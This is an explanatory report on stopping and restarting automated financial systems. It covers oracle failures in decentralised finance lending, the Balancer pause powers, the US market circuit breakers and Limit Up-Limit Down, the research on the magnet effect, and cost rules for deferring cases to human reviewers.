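According to Venus Protocol, Chainlink suspended its LUNA price feed at $0.107 on 12 May at about 09:20 UTC, when LUNA hit the feed's price floor. Venus kept lending at that price while LUNA fell to about $0.01. The Venus team noticed about four hours later. The fastest remedy was to pause the whole platform, which required several people to sign a transaction. They did so at about 15:15, nearly six hours after the feed stopped.

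The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022) quotes an early statement from Venus that two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA and borrowed about $13.5 million. The deposit was worth $24.6 million at the frozen price but only $2.3 million at the market price, so the borrowers could abandon it, keep the loan and gain about $11 million. Venus later identified three accounts and put the shortfall at about $14.2 million.

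Suspending a feed in extreme conditions can be sensible because it avoids publishing unreliable prices. The feed failed closed, but Venus failed open because its software kept using the last price as if it were current. Checking the price's age or comparing it with a second source could have stopped the lending much earlier. Venus later promised both checks. Under its plan, if a feed stops updating or differs too much from other prices, an alert goes out and a second feed takes over. If there is no second feed, the software pauses only that market.

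A smaller lender, Blizz Finance, lost about $8.3 million through the same feed. It had no reserve to cover the loss and did not intend to reopen, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*. Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* attributes Blizz's slow response to a timelock, an enforced delay before administrators' changes take effect. Timelocks protect customers from abuse by administrators, but a command that can only pause lending should be exempt from the delay.

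### Balancer: a power to stop that had expired

Balancer is a cryptocurrency exchange made of smart contracts called pools, which hold customers' money and trade it automatically. On 3 November 2025 attackers used a rounding error to drain more than $100 million from its pools on nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025).

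Balancer could pause some of the vulnerable pools but not others. It had traditionally allowed pausing only for the first six months after it launched each type of pool. *Payload PR*, a 2024 proposal to Balancer's members, noted that this window had closed for the version 5 stable pools, and that pausing could have prevented all the losses in a theft the year before. The proposal introduced version 6 pools with a four-year window, but existing version 5 pools stayed in use and still could not be paused.

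The proposal justified the time limit by warning that someone might coerce the people holding the pause power into shutting Balancer down for a long time. But customers can still withdraw money from a paused pool, and under the version 6 rules a pause expires automatically within six months of the window's end. With those protections, a long window seems much less dangerous than having no way to stop a theft.

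In January 2025 the security company Hypernative (2025) proposed software that would detect attacks and pause version 6 pools automatically, but have no other power over them. During the November attack it triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause was frozen, according to Rekt's *Balancer*. The attackers kept emptying pools that nobody could pause. Payment Expert's *Open source proves vital in $128m Balancer hack* (2025) reports that Balancer acknowledged the expired pause windows the same day.

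A supporter of wider automatic pausing, replying to a later proposal, said the version 6 pause had saved more than $19 million. Balancer's post-mortem put the theft at $121.1 million and the amount protected or recovered at $45.7 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. For some older pools, the only defence was to withdraw the money before the thieves did. Balancer and the security firm Certora withdrew about $4.1 million this way, according to Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*.

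### Restarting

A firm that restarts before it understands a fault may find the fault still there, as the Reserve Bank of Australia did in January 2026. A halt should therefore preserve the logs, the queue and the software version for investigators. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments, and none fully specified what to preserve or when operation may resume. In practice, a firm need not explain everything before it restarts. If it can show that an update caused the fault, it can return to the previous version and finish the diagnosis later.

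The next task is reconciliation, which means comparing the firm's records with those of its exchanges and banks. If a router's records show 10,000 shares filled, but the exchange filled another 600 just before the cancellations arrived, a firm that restarts from its own figure will have a hedge 600 shares too small. The usual danger with payments is sending the same one twice, so each needs a reference number that stays the same when someone resends it. In Tokyo, the need for reconciliation kept the market shut, because a reboot would have left brokers' systems showing orders that the exchange no longer had.

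To return the money that outside rescuers had saved, Balancer had to establish which individual customers owned each pool just before the attack. Many held their shares through other companies' contracts, so reconciliation involved tracing ownership through those contracts and checking the totals against the blockchain.

A system should have a stricter threshold for resuming than for stopping. Engineers call the difference between the two thresholds hysteresis. Suppose a broker halts its router when two price feeds differ by more than 2 per cent, and the gap in successive minutes is 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8, 2.3, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4 per cent. If the router resumes whenever the gap is below 2 per cent, it will stop three times in five minutes and trade on doubtful prices in between. If it waits for three readings in a row below 0.5 per cent, it will stop once and resume after the ninth minute.

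A stricter standard makes sense because a fault is far more likely just after a halt than on an ordinary morning. Suppose the broker thinks there is an even chance that its router is still faulty. A healthy router passes a check 99 per cent of the time and a faulty one 20 per cent. The chance of a fault is then about 17 per cent after one pass, 4 per cent after two and 0.8 per cent after three. In the previous section's example, pausing a router was worthwhile if the chance of a fault was above 2 per cent, so this broker should wait for three passes. The calculation assumes that the checks are independent; three checks that miss the same faults provide little more evidence than one.

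Some checks are meaningless during a halt. A stopped router sends no orders, so its order rate will look normal even if the router is still faulty. The firm has to run it again to find out, first with test orders and then with a small amount of real business. It might start with an exposure limit of $100,000, raise it to $1 million after ten minutes without problems, and later return to the usual $10 million. If the fault is still there and costs 7 per cent of the position, as Knight's did, the firm loses $7,000 at the first stage instead of $700,000 at the usual limit.

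A restart often brings heavy load, because payments have queued during the halt and some senders will have submitted theirs again. Small trials won't reveal a fault that appears only under heavy load. Releasing the queue gradually, with urgent payments first, makes checks for duplicate payments more likely to work.

Venus reopened its platform market by market. Its plan set the prices of LUNA and its sister currency to zero, which temporarily locked the accounts that held positions in them. Price changes during the pause affected other borrowers. According to ForkLog, Venus said it would let them repay their debts and would not sell their collateral because of those changes. Any lender that halts repayments needs a similar grace period.

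### Who may restart

More people should be able to stop a system than to restart it, because a mistaken restart usually does more harm than a few extra minutes of waiting. Hypernative's software can pause a Balancer pool but cannot reopen it. A trading firm might let any trader stop a strategy but require a risk manager who doesn't lose money while it is idle to approve the restart.

Someone must have the authority to restart the system, though. In June 2023, Balancer's emergency team put a whole class of pools into recovery mode because of a report it could not immediately verify or dismiss. Recovery mode simplifies withdrawals and turns off fees. The team came to believe that many of the pools could run normally, but it had to ask for the authority to turn recovery mode off, as Stake DAO's *[BIP-343] Grant emergencyDAO disable recovery mode on Weighted and ComposableStable pools* records.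 Members later granted that authority, according to Balancer's *Emergency subDAO*.

Balancer has also reduced the number of signatures its emergency team needs from four of seven members to three. If each member has a 50 per cent chance of responding within ten minutes, the chance of getting enough signatures rises from 50 to 77 per cent. But three dishonest or hacked members are now enough to act. That trade-off is reasonable for a pause, which can be reversed, but less so for a restart that might expose customers' money. For its restart, Venus required a vote of its members followed by a 48-hour wait.

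### Rehearsing the stop and the restart

A drill is most useful when it removes something the emergency plan relies on. If TSE had disabled the shared disk in a test and then tried to suspend trading, it would have found that the emergency command did not work. After the outage, it corrected the takeover setting within days and began building an emergency command that did not use the disk. It also planned regular drills with brokers in which the exchange reboots and reopens.

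Including the brokers matters because each company's system can work properly while the connection between them fails. On the day of the outage, a software supplier to many medium-sized brokers told TSE that it had never tested resending orders after a reboot and did not know whether it would work. TSE could not have found this out by testing only its own machines. It set up a council of brokers, investors and software suppliers to agree on the rules, which reported in March 2021, according to Japan Exchange Group.

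Firms can also replay past incidents by feeding recorded data into a test copy of the system. A lender could replay 12 May 2022, with one LUNA price stuck at $0.107 and another falling to $0.01, and measure how long its software takes to stop lending. It should then change the conditions, for instance by freezing both feeds, to prepare for failures that differ from the original. Replays are less useful for testing a plan to close positions, because recorded prices do not react to the firm's own selling, so the exit will look cheaper than it would be.

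Some faults appear only in the live system. After the theft, Hypernative tested its pause on Balancer's newest pools by freezing a pool type that nobody was yet using on one network, so a mistake would have cost almost nothing. An ordinary transfer triggered the pause, so the test showed that the pause worked, but not that the software could recognise an attack. Before the theft, Hypernative had rehearsed by pausing every pool on a watchlist in a test network, but the version 5 pools could not be paused at all. A firm should therefore begin a drill by listing everything that can move money and checking that it has a working way to stop each item.

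Drills have their own risks, as Knight found in 2011 when data from a weekend test stayed in use on Monday. Every drill should end with a check that the live system is back on live data, with its normal limits in force.

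## Pausing a whole market

When a firm stops its own system, the rest of the market stays open. Exchanges can stop trading for everyone to protect investors from price swings that no single firm controls. US exchanges do this in two ways. The market-wide circuit breaker pauses trading in all shares when a broad index falls far enough in a day. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) pauses trading in a single share or fund when its price moves too far within minutes.

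### The market-wide circuit breaker

The market-wide breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with its close on the previous trading day. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes three levels. A fall of 7 per cent (Level 1) or 13 per cent (Level 2) stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) ends trading for the day, whatever the time. If the index closed at 5,000 on Monday, trading on Tuesday would pause at 4,650 and again at 4,350, and end at 4,000.

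### Limit Up-Limit Down

LULD sets a price band around each stock and blocks trades outside it. The middle of the band is the reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The reference price changes only if it has been in effect for at least 30 seconds and the new average differs from it by at least 1 per cent.

The width of the band depends on the security. Tier 1 contains the members of the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, another index of large companies, along with heavily traded funds. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

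| Previous closing price | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | ±5% | ±10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | ±20% | ±20% |
| Below $0.75 | ±75% or $0.15, whichever is smaller | ±75% or $0.15, whichever is smaller |

In the last 25 minutes of the day the bands double for Tier 1 and for the cheaper Tier 2 securities.

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) uses the example of a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25, which gives a band from $23.75 to $26.25. The times and later prices below are invented.

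| Time | Best bid | Best offer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | $24.98 | $25.00 | Normal trading |
| 11:00:20 | $23.50 | $23.75 | A huge sell order uses up every bid inside the band, and a limit state begins |
| 11:00:35 | $23.50 | $23.75 | The limit state has lasted 15 seconds, so a five-minute pause begins |
| 11:05:35 | | | An auction reopens the stock at $24.40, and the new band is $23.18 to $25.62 |

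During the limit state, investors can still buy at $23.75, but nobody can sell to the bidder at $23.50 because that price is outside the band. Trading continues without a pause if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at $23.75 or the seller cancels the order. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock pauses it on every US market. Investors send in orders during the pause, and an auction then matches them at a single price, which becomes the new reference price. If bad news had made the stock worth only $22, the auction could reopen it at $22, so the pause would delay a justified price change but not prevent it.

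Like other detectors with a moving baseline, LULD can miss a slow fall. A stock that drops by 1 per cent a minute loses 26 per cent in half an hour without reaching a 5 per cent band, because its price is never more than about 3.5 per cent below the reference price. The market-wide breaker uses a reference that stays fixed all day, so a similar slide in the whole index would trigger it, but no equivalent breaker covers a single stock.

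### How the rules developed

US exchanges introduced the market-wide breaker in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by more than 20 per cent in one day in October 1987. Its thresholds were originally set in points, so as the index rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to reach them. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that on 27 October 1997 a fall of 350 points, only 4.54 per cent, stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. for half an hour. When trading resumed, prices fell so quickly that the index reached the next threshold, 550 points, at 3:30 p.m., and the market closed early. Exchanges then switched to wider thresholds, set as percentages. In 2013 they replaced the Dow with the S&P 500 and adopted the present levels.

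The market-wide breaker did not trigger during the flash crash of 6 May 2010 because the overall market had not fallen far enough. Yet between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, according to *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, a paper by SEC staff (Moise and Flaherty, 2017).

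In June 2010 exchanges began introducing breakers for single stocks. If a stock's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, its exchange paused trading in it for at least five minutes. But the pause could begin only after a trade at an extreme price, and that trade could itself be a mistake. Suppose a clerk tries to sell 100,000 shares instead of 1,000 in a $50 stock, and the last few shares sell for $44. Under the 2010 rule, the trade at $44 would pause the stock for everyone. Under Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), the shares can't sell below $47.50, and other investors have 15 seconds to buy what is left. Moise's *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis* adds that the 2010 breakers paused large stocks too often and that their reopening auctions worked poorly.

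These breakers also gave little protection against a faulty trading program. About half of the stocks that Knight's router disturbed most in 2012 never moved by 10 per cent, and a pause would still have left Knight holding the shares it had already bought.

LULD began replacing the single-stock breakers in April 2013. Moise and Flaherty found that large stocks then paused significantly less often than before, while Tier 2 securities paused more often. Most limit states ended within 15 seconds, as the designers had intended. But once LULD covered all securities throughout the day, exchanges cancelled more trades than under the old breakers. Cancelled trades are an imperfect measure of erroneous trades, because exchanges also cancel trades for other reasons.

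LULD has needed corrections. If a stock had no opening trade, its first reference price used to be the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which can be far apart early in the morning. A stock worth $25 with a bid of $10 and an offer of $30 would have had a reference price of $20, and even a 10 per cent band would have blocked trades at $25. Since a 2016 amendment, the reference price in such cases has been the previous day's close. In February 2020 the plan also stopped doubling the bands during the first 15 minutes of trading.

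### 24 August 2015

On Monday, 24 August 2015, US share prices dropped sharply at the open. The SEC examined the episode in a research note, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the note's summary. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 (SPY) opened 5.2 per cent below its previous close and was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35. By 9:40 it had risen above its opening price.

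The market-wide breaker did not trigger, even though the fund had fallen by more than 7 per cent, because the official index had fallen by only 5.2 per cent. The index used prices from each company's main exchange, and the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), whose opening process is partly manual, was slow to open many stocks. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 stocks it listed, and the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. The breaker was therefore relying on out-of-date prices, as a trading program does when its price feed freezes. It is less clear that a halt would have helped, since a 15-minute pause starting at 9:35 would have lasted well past the recovery.

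LULD, by contrast, paused trading 1,278 times, according to the SEC count reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. More than 1,000 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. These products are mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like a company's but represent a basket of investments. The affected products paused three times each on average, so a typical one was closed for at least 15 minutes. Most funds did not pause. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, count 302 paused funds among 1,569.

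Normally, market makers keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the holdings are worth $100 and the fund trades at $98, a market maker can buy the fund, sell the holdings and keep the $2 difference. This pushes the two prices back together, but it works only when the fund and its holdings are both trading.

Suppose a fund holds 20 stocks worth $5 each. Eighteen fall by 5 per cent, and the other two are not trading but would be 20 per cent lower if they opened. A program that uses the last available prices values the fund at $95.50, although it is worth $93.50. If the program offers to buy at $95, other traders will sell it overpriced shares. A sensible market maker will notice that two prices are stale and either bid much less or stop bidding. But if many market makers protect themselves this way at once, the fund's price can collapse, leaving the whole market less stable.

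Industry participants described much the same problem in survey responses on the SEC's website. They said market makers' highly automated systems lacked the prices needed to quote narrow spreads on hundreds of products. They also said five minutes was too short for the underlying markets to settle, so some thinly traded stocks and funds paused again almost as soon as they reopened.

Pauses also slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015) notes in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* that about 60 per cent of them came while prices were rising from their lows. Suppose a fund worth $95 had dropped to $70 and its band was 10 per cent. If each auction reopened it at the edge of the band, it could pause at $77, $84.70 and $93.17 before returning to $95. By the definitions used here, the pauses during the recovery were false halts, because prices were moving in the right direction.

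Closed stocks do not fully explain the funds' price swings. Nadig points out that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 suffered a similar discount although it held no NYSE-listed shares. Gerig and Murphy trace the swings to a surge in trading and a retreat by the firms that normally quote prices. The quarter of funds with the largest surges in volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter with the largest falls in the number of shares bid for or offered were five times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest falls.

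An SEC statement, *How Can the Markets Best Adapt to the Rapid Growth of ETFs*, asks whether a market-wide circuit breaker should depend on the number of halted securities instead of the size of the price fall. Counting halts would have helped on 24 August, when widespread pauses were a clearer sign of trouble than the index. But many small stocks could pause while the rest of the market was working well, so the count would need to give large stocks more weight.

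### Pauses in 2025

The LULD Plan Operating Committee, made up of the exchanges and FINRA, counted 10,763 pauses in 2025, up from 8,787 in 2024. The 2025 total averages about 43 a day, compared with 1,278 on 24 August 2015 alone. Limit states rose to 97,195, and 11.1 per cent of them became pauses. The rest ended within the 15-second wait, without a pause.

Pauses were concentrated at the start of the day. The first 15 minutes had 1,823 pauses, about five times as many per minute as the middle of the day. Pauses were also concentrated in smaller companies. The table shows the sum of the committee's average daily figures divided by the number of securities.

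| Type of security | Average number of securities | Pauses a day | Pauses a day per 1,000 securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 stocks, $3 or more | 1,013 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tier 2 stocks, $3 or more | 4,434 | 30.6 | 6.9 |
| Tier 2 stocks, $0.75 to $3 | 984 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Tier 2 stocks, under $0.75 | 268 | 7.0 | 26 |
| Tier 1 exchange-traded products | 1,308 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Tier 2 exchange-traded products, without leverage | 2,471 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

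Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or more accounted for about 65 per cent of all pauses, largely because there are so many of them. A stock under $0.75 was almost four times as likely to pause on a given day.

The committee concluded that its evaluation did not suggest a need to recalibrate the bands. The share of limit states that became pauses had barely changed from 11.7 per cent the year before, and pauses and limit states were spread across the day much as they had been in 2024. This consistency does not show that the bands are the right width. To judge that, the committee would also need to know how many pauses interrupted justified price changes and how many bad trades happened inside the bands.

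An ordinary year is also a poor guide to a crisis. Exchange-traded products accounted for only about 4 per cent of the pauses in the table, but for most of those on 24 August 2015. The next test may be overnight trading, which US exchanges planned to begin in December 2026. LULD covers only 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., and the committee was preparing a proposal for price bands between 9:00 p.m. and 4:00 a.m., when there are usually fewer buyers and sellers.

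### Whether a nearby threshold hastens selling

An investor who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with shares while the market is closed. If many investors do this, the halt arrives sooner. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

A trading-halt rule in China seems to have sped up selling in January 2016. Under the new rule, trading paused for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large stocks fell by 5 per cent and ended for the day when it fell by 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the second threshold seven minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On 7 January it reached both thresholds again, in a session that lasted 30 minutes, and the regulator suspended the rule that day. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. But Chinese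 shares had been unstable for months, and two days are too little evidence to tell how much of the selling the rule caused.

The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows how the effect can arise even when nobody panics. The model, as set out in the 2017 version, has a riskless bond and one stock, which pays a single dividend at the end of the period. Two groups of investors disagree about how fast the dividend will grow. Each tries to maximise the logarithm of its final wealth, so neither will accept any chance of losing everything. They trade continuously, without trading costs or private information. If the stock falls by a set percentage from its opening price, the market closes until the dividend is paid.

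Without a circuit breaker, a stock's price is the average of optimists' and pessimists' valuations, weighted by each group's wealth. If optimists value the stock at $100 and have 80 per cent of the wealth, while pessimists value it at $90, the price is about $98. The optimists borrow to buy extra shares, which they can do safely because they can sell if the price drops.

When the market closes, the optimists can no longer sell their shares. A large enough fall in the dividend would then leave them unable to repay their loans, so they must clear all their debt by the time it closes. The pessimists must be willing to buy the shares the optimists sell, so the price drops to the pessimists' valuation of $90. The optimists foresee this and start selling earlier. Prices become lower and more volatile as they near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. The effect is strongest when pessimists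 hold little of the wealth. If they held 80 per cent, the price would already be about $92 and would have only $2 left to fall.

The model's closure lasts until the end of the period, so the model fits China's second threshold better than a 15-minute US halt, which gives investors less reason to sell early. The model also leaves out panic and poor information, the problems that breakers are supposed to solve. It is therefore good evidence that breakers do some harm, but not that the harm exceeds the benefit. In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues find that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It does more harm when they trade mainly to share risk and less when they trade on irrational beliefs.

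The researchers then tested the model's predictions on data from 2013 to 2020 for E-mini futures, heavily traded contracts that follow the S&P 500. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that they continuously measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold, including on days without a halt. As the market got closer to a threshold, volatility and trading volume increased and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster near the threshold, as the model predicts. These results support the magnet effect, but a market that has dropped by 6 per cent is usually volatile for other reasons, such as the news that caused the drop. To separate the breaker's effect from these other causes, researchers would need to observe similar falls in a market without a breaker.

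The US breaker triggered four times in ten days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, each time at Level 1. The World Federation of Exchanges describes its researchers' study of these halts in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The researchers used detailed trading data to compare conditions before and after each halt for the smallest members of the S&P 500 and similar companies just outside the index. On average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. Traders also tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts.

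The federation represents exchanges, which designed and run the breakers, and its chief executive presented the results as proof that the US design is adequate. Comparing the two groups of companies can show whether belonging to the index matters, but not what would have happened without a halt, because a market-wide halt stops both groups. A less favourable finding was that firms that quote prices were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after pauses in single stocks.

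Other research on the same month is mixed. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in most of nine halts in six countries, trading volume fell and the market became steadier as it approached the limit. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between bids and offers increased immediately after US markets reopened, but trading volume also rose and investors bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey that the market showed "no obvious signs" of dysfunction as it neared the threshold in March 2020 and would probably have been fine without the halts.

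*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, ESMA, 2020), the largest of these studies, examines pauses in individual securities. It covers pauses between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments traded in the EU. Prices were significantly less volatile after a pause, and the pauses did not impair the market's ability to find the right price. But the gap between bids and offers widened, making trading more expensive.

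Research has found that a pause on one exchange can affect trading on others. When a security's main exchange paused it, other European exchanges could keep trading it, but trading there nearly stopped because investors waited for the main exchange's auction price. An automated system therefore can't assume it can sell elsewhere during a pause, even if another exchange is open.

### Why halt days alone are weak evidence

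Exchanges pause trading when volatility is unusually high, and volatility that high usually falls on its own. Suppose a stock has bursts of extreme volatility that each last three minutes. If every burst triggers a five-minute pause, trading will always be calmer afterwards, even if the pause has no effect. This could partly explain the fall in volatility that Guillaumie and colleagues found, and the improvements after the March 2020 halts.

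Studying only halt days also exaggerates the magnet effect. If the market is down 6 per cent and is equally likely to rise or fall from there, it will drop to 7 per cent before it recovers to 5 per cent about half the time. A study of halt days alone leaves out the recoveries, so the market falls the last percentage point in every case it examines. The threshold then seems to pull prices towards it even if it had no effect. Because this bias favours finding a magnet effect, studies that looked at halt days and found none deserve some extra weight. But the US evidence comes from only four halts in one crisis, and data on thousands of stocks do not solve this, because the stocks were all reacting to the same news.

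Evidence on what happens after a pause is similarly ambiguous. Moise found that prices reversed direction after 76 per cent of LULD pauses in Tier 1 and 79 per cent in Tier 2 in early 2020. This suggests that most pauses followed a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers rather than important news. The pauses may have given the missing traders time to arrive, but those traders might have arrived anyway.

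Moise also compared securities that paused with others that reached their bands but did not pause, and found that those that paused were more expensive to trade. But a security avoids a pause because someone trades with the waiting order within 15 seconds, so the ones that paused may already have been harder to trade.

Some researchers have found better comparisons. Because the auctions after a suspension varied in length for reasons unrelated to the stock, *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014) can estimate the effect of a longer halt, though not the effect of having a halt at all. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied halts in E-mini futures that began just after the release of economic data. They show that the rules for triggering a halt make standard estimates of the news's effect on prices unreliable. Their test compares the actual price change across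 the halt with the change implied by other observable factors. It can show whether the price after a halt is wrong, but not whether the price would have been more accurate had trading continued, which an exchange would also need to know.

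## Deciding which cases a person should see

An automated system can approve a case, refuse it, or, if the case is doubtful, defer that single case to a person. Each review takes staff time and keeps a customer waiting, so the bank needs a rule for choosing which cases justify one.

### The reject rule

C. K. Chow published the classic rule in 1970. It assumes that all errors cost the same and that passing a case to someone else costs a fraction c of what an error costs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version for two possible answers, where "rejection" means that the machine declines to decide, not that it refuses the payment. If p is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, the software refuses the payment when p is above 1 − c, approves it when p is below c, and otherwise passes it to a person. If c is 0.2, a payment with a 70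 per cent chance of fraud goes to a person, while the software refuses one with an 85 per cent chance.

In finance the two errors seldom cost the same. Suppose a wrong approval costs L, a wrong refusal costs G, and a review costs r and always gives the right answer. The expected costs are:

- approve: p × L
- refuse: (1 − p) × G
- review: r

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss from approving a fraudulent payment, G the loss from refusing a genuine one, and r the cost of a review. On average, approving costs less than reviewing when p < r ÷ L, and refusing costs less than reviewing when p > 1 − r ÷ G. If L is $200, G is $20 and r is $4, the software should approve payments with a fraud probability below 2 per cent, refuse those above 80 per cent and send the rest to a person. A payment with a 10 per cent chance of fraud would cost $20 on average to approve, $18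 to refuse and $4 to review.

Without reviewers, the two-way cost rule would set a single cut-off at 9.1 per cent. Review is most valuable at that point, where either automatic choice costs about $18. If a review cost more than that, the bank would have no reason to review anything. Review costs vary, since a business loan may take hours to review and a card purchase a minute. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which each case has its own review cost.

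### When the reviewer can be wrong

Suppose reviewers miss a share m of frauds and wrongly refuse a share f of honest payments. A review then costs

r + p × m × L + (1 − p) × f × G

and the software should defer when p is between

(r + fG) ÷ ((1 − m)L + fG) and ((1 − f)G − r) ÷ ((1 − f)G + mL)

The table keeps the same dollar costs and takes its error rates from *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of Brazil's instant payment system, Pix. The researchers assumed these rates rather than measuring them.

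| Reviewer | Frauds caught | Honest payments wrongly refused | Defer when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 2% to 80% |
| Looking for account takeovers | 85% | 3% | 2.7% to 31% |
| Looking for scams | 55% | 3% | 4.2% to 14% |

Reviewers have less evidence of a scam than of an account takeover, because a scam victim makes the payment personally, whereas a thief often leaves traces such as an unfamiliar phone. The band of scam probabilities at which a payment should go to review is therefore narrower. Its top falls much further than its bottom rises, because each scam a reviewer lets through costs the bank $200, and more of the payments near the top are scams. At a 20 per cent chance of a scam, refusing the payment costs $16 on average and reviewing it costs about $22.

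That result is uncomfortable because four in five of the customers refused at that level would be honest. Giving the reviewer, or the software, more evidence may be better. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives the example of a bank that can buy an account's recent history or a report on the customer's device before it decides. Suppose 100 payments each have a 10 per cent chance of fraud, and a device report costs 50 cents. The reports correctly clear 80 of the 90 honest payments but also wrongly clear one of the ten frauds. If a perfect reviewer handles the other 19, the total cost is $326, compared with $400 for reviewing all 100.

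### How many errors each review prevents

In selective classification, a machine-learning model decides a case only when its confidence score is high enough. Designers judge such a model by plotting its errors against its coverage, the share of cases it decides automatically. For example, a hypothetical lender with 1,000 applications sends the least certain ones to a person first.

| Deferred | Decided automatically | Wrong automatic decisions | Error rate |
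|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 71 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 900 | 31 | 3.4% |
| 200 | 800 | 16 | 2.0% |
| 400 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |

The first 100 reviews prevent 40 errors in automatic decisions, the next 100 prevent 15, and the last 200 prevent 10. Chow proved that the slope of the curve of errors against reviews equals the rejection threshold, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the lender should stop at 200, because each review after that prevents only 0.05 errors on average.

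The 1 per cent error rate in the last row excludes the reviewers' errors. If reviewers get a tenth of their cases wrong, deferring 400 applications produces 46 errors in total, while deferring 200 produces 36. The total rises because the model was wrong on only 5 per cent of the extra 200, half the reviewers' error rate.

### Why confidence fails on unfamiliar cases

Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible to obtain in practice. Fumera and others showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off, according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). The estimates need to be accurate only near the two cut-offs, however. If the software refuses every payment with a chance of fraud above 80 per cent, it makes no difference whether a payment's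 true chance is 88 or 96 per cent.

A review band, which sends borderline scores to a person, can miss large errors on unfamiliar cases. Suppose a credit model has learned from salaried applicants that people with higher incomes default less. A self-employed applicant then reports ten times the highest income in the training data. The model may extend the pattern and estimate almost no chance of default, although its training data includes no similar applicants. That estimate falls well outside the review band, so nobody looks at the application.

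Relying on a large language model's own statements of confidence is particularly risky. Research covered by *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found these statements strongly overconfident and linked them to excessive reliance and more errors by users. A firm can also measure self-consistency by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often its answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues use this signal in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) but note that consistent answers can still be wrong.

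Zeimarani and colleagues show that when fraud scores deteriorate, blocking the payments with the highest scores can do more harm than letting every payment through. They added noise to their simulated scores until many reached the maximum, and the blocking rule then wrongly refused about 423,000 transfers. They estimate that the harm from these refusals and the remaining fraud together cost 7.8 times the money that victims stood to lose, compared with 0.78 times if every payment had gone through.

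A firm can separately estimate how unfamiliar a case is. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested such estimates on a large set of eye-clinic data, including cases unlike the training data, and found them promising. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible answers instead of one. If the set for a loan applicant contains both "will repay" and "will default", the lender can refer the case to a person. The method can guarantee that the set contains the true answer for, say, 95 per cent of applicants overall. But if 2 per cent of applicants are unusual, the sets could be wrong for all of them and the guarantee would still hold.

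### Learning to defer

In 2018 David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel objected that a rule based only on the model's confidence does not account for how well the person would do. They proposed learning to defer, in which developers train the model and the deferral rule together and count the person's errors as well as the model's. In the simplest version, the software defers when the person is more likely than the model to be right.

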